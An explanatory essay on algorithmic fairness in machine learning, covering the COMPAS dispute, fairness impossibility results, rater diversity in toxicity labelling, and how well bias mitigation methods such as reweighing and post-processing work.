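Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants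 and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, the identity would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, a wider gap, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended (28%, against 48% for white defendants).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people scored at 70% really are positive. The average score of people whose true answer is "yes", $s_1$, must be the same in both groups. So must the average score of people whose true answer is "no", $s_0$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its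 base rate:

$$p=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0,\quad\text{and so}\quad p\,(1-s_1)=(1-p)\,s_0$$

If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the same for both groups, two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only when $s_1=1$ and $s_0=0$, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal. This result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

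A later paper, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet even two of three fairness conditions: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates at every cut-off, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. It also proves that passing a finite list of tests never proves that a model is fair if the two groups' data differ at all, because some further test will detect a difference. This second result is a weaker objection to a list like Duke's than it sounds, because the theorem counts every difference in the data as a failure, including differences that nobody would call unfair.

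### Is approximate fairness good enough?

The proofs are about exact equality, which few builders need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false-positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. When they allowed a small margin, they found many possible models that met false-positive, false-negative and PPV parity together, even when base rates differed moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets supported this.

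In the worked example, a better model could keep the gaps between A and B below 10 points on three measures, even though their base rates are 30 points apart. Suppose it accepts 40 qualified and 6 unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 2 unqualified people from B. The true-positive rates are still 80%, the false-positive rates are 12% and 2.5%, and the shares of accepted people who are qualified are 87% and 89%.

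This works partly because the new model makes fewer mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues showed how far from equal base rates and perfect prediction a model can be and still meet the conditions approximately. It also works because the margin is measured in percentage points. An unqualified person from A is still almost five times as likely to be accepted as one from B, which people in B might not consider close enough.

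Bell and colleagues also found that fairness can be easier to achieve when there are few places to fill. This is likely because a model that accepts very few people has a very low false-positive rate for every group, so the rates can differ by only a few percentage points. Here too, the ratio between them could be large.

Other replies change the problem. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, a builder can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions made from them. The same paper assumes people can change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, so base rates are no longer fixed, and finds that equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*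 (2026) recommends addressing the social causes of unequal base rates, which would remove the conflict but take too long to help a builder with a model to release.

### Choosing a definition

After the definitions and the types of bias, Duke's chapter has sections headed "Measuring Fairness" and "Fairness Tools". Mehrabi and colleagues, whose list she uses, advise choosing a definition to suit the context and application. In practice this mostly means working out who is harmed by each kind of mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. If a screening test leads only to a second look, missed cases matter most, so equal false-negative rates make sense. If the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates are a better fit. If a doctor reads a risk score and applies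 one cut-off to everybody, the score needs to be calibrated.

Builders should also check whether enforcing a definition would help anyone. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes data, with race included in the model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had a risk above the 1.5% cut-off for screening. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise screening rates, but it would mean lowering the cut-off to about 1% for white patients and raising it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. This would give some white patients unnecessary tests and deny some Asian patients tests they needed. Equalising false-negative rates had much the same effect. Such equality has little value when everyone who would benefit from screening can have it.

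The choice is different when resources are limited. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to share out free rides to court in an imaginary city where Black residents lived further away and so cost more to transport. Only 19% chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular plan gave half the rides to each group, matching the city's population, but led to 20 more people being jailed. This small online poll suggests that many people will give up some efficiency for a more even distribution.

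The choice of definition also depends on how far the labels can be trusted. Definitions that compare errors or the meaning of scores rely on the recorded answer being correct. In the COMPAS data, the recorded answer is whether police arrested someone again, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If Amazon's labels came from prejudiced hiring decisions, equalized odds would only have ensured that its tool reproduced those decisions equally accurately for women and men. Demographic parity does not use the labels, so the case for it is stronger when they are suspect and the difference in base rates may result from bias.

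Reporting results under several definitions of fairness is worthwhile, whichever one a builder picks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies using a single measure can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see.

### Lorenz curves in Duke's later book

Duke wrote her next book, *Responsible AI in Practice* (2025), with Paolo Giudici of the University of Pavia's economics and management department. They present a framework for assessing risk called SAFE-HAI, short for "Safe Human-centered AI", which covers accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness and several other principles. They use Lorenz curves to measure risk and inequality across these principles.

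Economists use Lorenz curves to show how unequal incomes are. They line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. If everyone earned the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The further it sags below the diagonal, the greater the inequality. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality on a scale from 0 to 1 and equals twice the area between the two lines.

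The framework's statistics also include the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Rank Graduation Accuracy extends this to outcomes with more than two values. According to *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025), it derives from the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient and equals AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. The book also includes Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

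To compare groups, a builder can plot a benefit instead of income. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020), for example, uses each group's average benefit from a recommendation system. In the worked example, group B makes up half of the applicants but gets only 32 of the 82 acceptances, or 39%. The curve therefore passes through 39% at the halfway point, compared with 50% under perfect equality, and the Gini coefficient is 0.11. But if the benefit is a qualified person's chance of acceptance, both groups have 80% and the curve is a straight diagonal. The result depends on which benefit the builder plots, so the builder still has to choose between definitions of fairness.

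The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a related set of Lorenz-curve methods that measure fairness as prediction bias across population groups. Atif and Giudici (2026) have since developed this part further in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, where they write that fairness had been "less formalized" than the other measures in this family. They rank everyone by how far the model's prediction was from the actual outcome, draw a curve for each group showing how its errors build up along that ranking, and score the model by how close the curves are, with 1 meaning identical.

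The score can mislead when one group is much smaller. In a simulation where the minority was 10% of the population, Atif and Giudici deliberately made one model's predictions worse for the minority, but its fairness score rose from 0.59 to 0.72. A statistical test that corrects for group size gave the right answer, so they recommend using the score and the test together.

They then applied the method to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. All four kinds of model failed the test, though none used the applicant's race as an input. The inputs did include the neighbourhood's minority population, a more direct proxy for race than a postcode. Removing the loan's purpose from the inputs improved the fairness score most, but made the predictions less accurate and left a significant disparity. The models predicted whether lenders had refused applications, not whether borrowers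 would have repaid, so a model that reproduced prejudiced refusals perfectly would have had no errors for the test to detect.

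## What does the book tell builders to do, and does it work?

The New York mortgage models learned from lenders' past refusals, so a builder trying to fix them would have to start with the data. Duke also starts with data. In her chapter-by-chapter summary for Future Medicine, she calls it "the bedrock for AI technologies" and asks builders to check its accuracy, quality and legal status, including copyright.

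### Collecting and documenting data

Duke also told Future Medicine that builders of medical AI should train on datasets that "represent samples equal to the world's populations". This would help groups that current datasets mostly miss, but matching the population is not always enough. The textbook chapter *Fairness* gives the example of Sikhs, who make up less than 0.2% of the US population. A proportionate dataset of 10,000 Americans would include fewer than 20 Sikhs, so a builder may have to over-represent small groups. The world's population is also the wrong target for a model that will serve one city's hospitals.

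Chapter 3 recommends datasheets and data cards, which record where a dataset came from, who is in it and what it is for. It also recommends model cards, which document a finished model and can list its error rates for each group. Duke told Verdict that companies should also upload their datasets to a public directory. Tiny Images is a fair test of that advice. Outsiders could find the slurs in it because it was public, but it took them about fourteen years. To complete a datasheet, someone would have had to describe the labels at the start.

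Publishing data about people can harm them. Once others had copied the Tiny Images dataset, its creators could only ask them to delete their copies, which included photographs of women who had never agreed to appear. *Building Better Datasets* (2024), which draws on interviews with dataset creators, therefore covers privacy, consent and unintended uses as well as documentation.

Representative data is expensive. Duke told The Record that including people from the Global South means going there to photograph them and their cultures, and that many companies don't think the profit justifies it. She offers synthetic data as a partial solution, where a builder collects a small sample of real pictures and a program generates more like them. She said this was "still a bit cost heavy" and emphasized rigorous data ethics more.

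That caution is sensible, because a generator can only vary what it has learned. If the real sample has 20 people from one region, 2,000 generated faces may look varied but add little information about how people there differ. If the labels are prejudiced, the generated examples may reproduce the prejudice.

Synthetic data can still help, at least with tables of records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk. One method, FairSMOTE, generates extra records for under-represented groups and removes labels that look biased. In 24 tasks it raised the share of the disadvantaged group who got the favourable prediction, and it lowered that share in none. On average, the model accepted 68.7% of qualified people in that group, up from 60.5%, but it also accepted 27.9% of unqualified people, up from 22.9%.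 Because FairSMOTE also removes labels, these changes can't be attributed to the synthetic data alone. Results from tabular data also don't show that generated photographs would work.

### Who labels the data, and who builds the model?

Chapter 6 has a "Rater Diversity Case Study" about Jigsaw, the Google unit that builds tools for detecting abusive comments. The case study almost certainly describes *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), because three of the paper's four authors worked at Jigsaw and the book's subheadings closely follow the paper's. Earlier researchers had found that Jigsaw's scoring service, Perspective, tended to rate comments in African American English as more toxic than other comments.

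Goyal and colleagues used three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither (the control pool). All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had chosen two thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups. Five raters from each pool marked each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also marked insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

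On average, the pools barely differed. The odds of a control rater calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater, and the control and African American pools did not differ significantly. The largest gap was over threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

On about one individual comment in eight, however, the control pool's average differed from each other pool's average by at least a full point, and the differences went in both directions. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, marked as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour.

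The researchers then trained a model on each pool's labels and measured its AUC, with toxic comments as the positive cases.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detection | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

No pool's model was best on both. The model trained on African American raters' labels also handled comments containing "muslim" better than the control model did, but did worse with "gay" and "queer". A builder therefore needs raters from the groups the comments are about, and "diverse" raters in general may not be enough. The test scores also need some caution. The labels in the existing test sets did not come from specialised pools, so a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right.

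Adding a few diverse raters to a large pool would change little if the majority still decides. The study put the LGBTQ share of the US population at 4.5%. At that rate, only about 21% of randomly chosen panels of five would include an LGBTQ rater, and fewer than one in a thousand would have an LGBTQ majority. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an alternative called "jury learning", in which moderators choose the kinds of rater whose judgments the model should use. In a test, moderators picked juries more diverse than the full set of raters, which changed 14% of toxicity decisions. Whether the new decisions are better depends on whose judgment should count, and the system leaves that choice to the moderator.

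Duke also blames the teams that build the systems. She told The Record, without giving a source for the figure, that they are "literally 90% white men" who collect data about people like themselves, though not out of malice. The explanation might fit a photograph collection with few people from the Global South, since a more varied team might notice who was missing. It doesn't fit Tiny Images, whose labels came from a database of English nouns, or Amazon's CVs, which came from whoever had applied.

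The Jigsaw study supports her claim only indirectly, because labelling comments about your own group is different from designing a model. Technical training is not enough either. In a 2023 paper that Black and Stoyanovich reprint in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, Black, Naidu and colleagues describe an exercise with 37 students who had all taken a machine learning course. Even after a lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students struggled to work out where unfairness came from and what would fix it. Neither study compared models built by different kinds of team, so a company cannot use them to estimate how much bias it would remove by hiring differently.

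### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on reducing bias and sorts the methods into three families. Preprocessing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes the finished model's outputs. Duke's chapter 9 has sections on all three.

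**Reweighing** is a standard preprocessing method. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more during training. The weight for each combination of group $a$ and label $y$ is

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the earlier example, groups A and B have 100 people each, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B. Group A therefore makes up 50% of the records, and 35% of all the people are qualified. Qualified people from A make up 25% of the records, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7.

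| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |
| A, unqualified | 50 | 1.3 | 65 |
| B, qualified | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, unqualified | 80 | 0.8125 | 65 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%. During training, a mistake about a qualified person from B counts 2.5 times as much as one about a qualified person from A.

Reweighing favours demographic parity but doesn't guarantee it. A model given only each person's group would estimate 50% for A and 20% for B without the weights, and 35% for both with them. A perfect model would still fail demographic parity, because the weights don't change the correct answer for anyone. Reweighing matters most between these extremes, where predictions are uncertain and would otherwise depend on group or a proxy for it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it narrowed the average gap in selection rates from 14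 percentage points to 6.

**In-processing** often adds a penalty to the training objective, so that the model minimises

$$\text{error}+\lambda\times\text{gap between groups}$$

The builder chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much a gap between groups counts. In the earlier made-up example about training objectives, Model A makes slightly fewer errors overall than Model B (8.5% against 8.7%), but its gap between groups is 35 points, while B's is 7. B scores better with any $\lambda$ above about 0.007.

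Another in-processing method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict people's protected attribute from the first model's output, and trains the first to make that prediction fail. It is easy to confuse with the "adversarial training" in chapter 9, which is not a method for treating groups equally. Duke (2023) says in *Robustness* that the chapter is about cyberattacks and stable performance, and her summary for Future Medicine describes adversarial training as a defence against attacks.

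**Post-processing** typically sets a different cut-off for each group, or changes decisions that were close to the cut-off. It suits a company that has bought a model and cannot retrain it. But two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, which may be illegal.

Black, Naidu and colleagues describe how that risk shaped an investigation of Upstart, an American lender. In 2020 the company, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to examine Upstart's lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between approval rates for Black and white applicants. They ruled out fixes that used race to alter the model, and tried one combination of inputs after another. They found a less discriminatory model, with somewhat worse predictions, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated the original.

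### Do the methods work?

Bias mitigation methods often don't work. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. Fairness improved in only 46% of cases. The models' performance fell in 42% to 66% of cases, depending on how it was measured, and both fairness and performance fell in 25%. No method was best in every case.

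The loss of accuracy can be small. *BiasGuard* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 0.09% with the new post-processing method it proposes, 0.21% with an older method that changes borderline decisions, and 0.63% with another older method that adjusts cut-offs. The two older methods also made fairness worse in that test.

The most useful advice in Chapter 9 may be its section on establishing "a strong baseline model". Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared about a dozen fairness methods with an ordinary image model on seven collections of pictures. They tuned every model separately for each collection, which took more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned ordinary model. Some earlier successes may therefore have come from tuning the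 new method more carefully than the baseline.

Data augmentation, also a heading in chapter 9, did best. It trains the model on randomly altered copies of its pictures. Overall performance improved on all seven collections, and the worse-served group did about as well as before or better on each. But the gap between groups' scores widened on five of the seven, usually by less than one percentage point, because the better-served group gained more. These figures don't clearly support Tan and colleagues' description of the method as a consistent gain for equality.

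Duke's chapter also suggests using pretrained models, which someone else has trained on a large dataset. Tan and colleagues found that these often improved accuracy without harming disadvantaged groups. A bigger model isn't necessarily fairer, though. When they moved from the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to the 90-billion one, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.0%, but the average gap between groups widened from 10.1 to 11.1 points.

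Builders can now also have a language model make the prediction, and they can reduce bias through the wording of the prompt or the choice of worked examples. According to *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), the older methods consistently did better on tables of real-world data.

### Does equality come from making people worse off?

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures encourage "levelling down", in which every group ends up worse off or the better-off group drops to the level of the worst. This defeats the field's original purpose of helping disadvantaged groups.

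This happened on one of Tan and colleagues' tasks, recognising wavy hair in photographs of men and women. A penalty on gaps cut the difference in accuracy from 6.8 points to 5.9, but accuracy fell for both sexes, from about 90.5% to 89.1% for one and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the other.

Chen and colleagues reply that decisions based on tables of data usually follow a different pattern. Across their eight methods and 32 tasks, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The 32 tasks came from only five datasets, so the evidence is narrower than the number of tasks suggests. Chen and colleagues suggest that image models are more prone to levelling down because they can fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do badly on new images.

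They also applied the best of the eight methods to the disadvantaged group alone, leaving the other group's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Scores on standard fairness measures were often worse than when the method covered everyone, because the advantaged group's results no longer fell closer to the disadvantaged group's.

The one-sided method works only if the builder can say "yes" more often. It produced about 33 more favourable decisions per 1,000 people than the original model, compared with 23 for the ordinary version. A bank might accept that, but an employer with ten vacancies has to turn someone away for each extra person it hires. The extra acceptances also included unqualified people. Chen and colleagues count a wrong "yes" as a benefit to the person who gets it, but a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them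 worse off. Builders should therefore report each group's results before and after mitigation, as well as the gap between the groups.

### Privacy

Duke recommends differential privacy for large models trained on data from the internet, but notes in chapter 8 that it can also disadvantage small groups. The method reduces the influence of unusual examples and adds random noise. Suppose a program reports how many people in a group are qualified, after adding noise that typically shifts the count by 5. This changes the rate by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000, but by 10 points in a group of 50.

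Training a model is more complicated than counting, but it puts small groups at a disadvantage for the same reason. Collecting more data about them would help, and so would reducing the noise, but less noise would weaken privacy for people who may already be easy to identify because their group is small.

### Testing before and after release

Duke told Verdict that companies should test for bias with benchmarks that match the possible uses of their technology. Tan and colleagues' results show why. One of their seven datasets, Waterbirds, tests whether a model can recognise a bird against an unusual background, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for social bias. A method called OxonFair raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 90.3% and nearly halved the gap between groups. It improved neither accuracy nor the gap on the photographs of men and women, so a company that had tested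 it only on Waterbirds would have greatly overestimated its benefit for photographs of people.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* found that artificially balanced test data can make a language model look fairer than it is. Balanced data is useful for measuring errors in a small group, but the builder also needs test data that resembles the people the system will judge.

Even a good test before release only measures the system as it was when tested. Companies change their models, as Upstart did during its investigation, and a product's users change too. Duke recommends "ongoing analysis and extensive testing" for medical AI, and Black, Naidu and colleagues want bias testing to continue for as long as any system is in use.

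Some problems appear only once a system is running. *Fairness* describes how a crime-prediction model can help produce the data that seems to confirm its predictions. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but police send 60% of their patrols to the first. About 60% of the crimes they record will be in that neighbourhood, and a model trained on those records will recommend sending 60% of patrols there again. The model would look accurate every year if it were checked against new police records. To find the error, someone would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where police patrol, such as a survey of residents.
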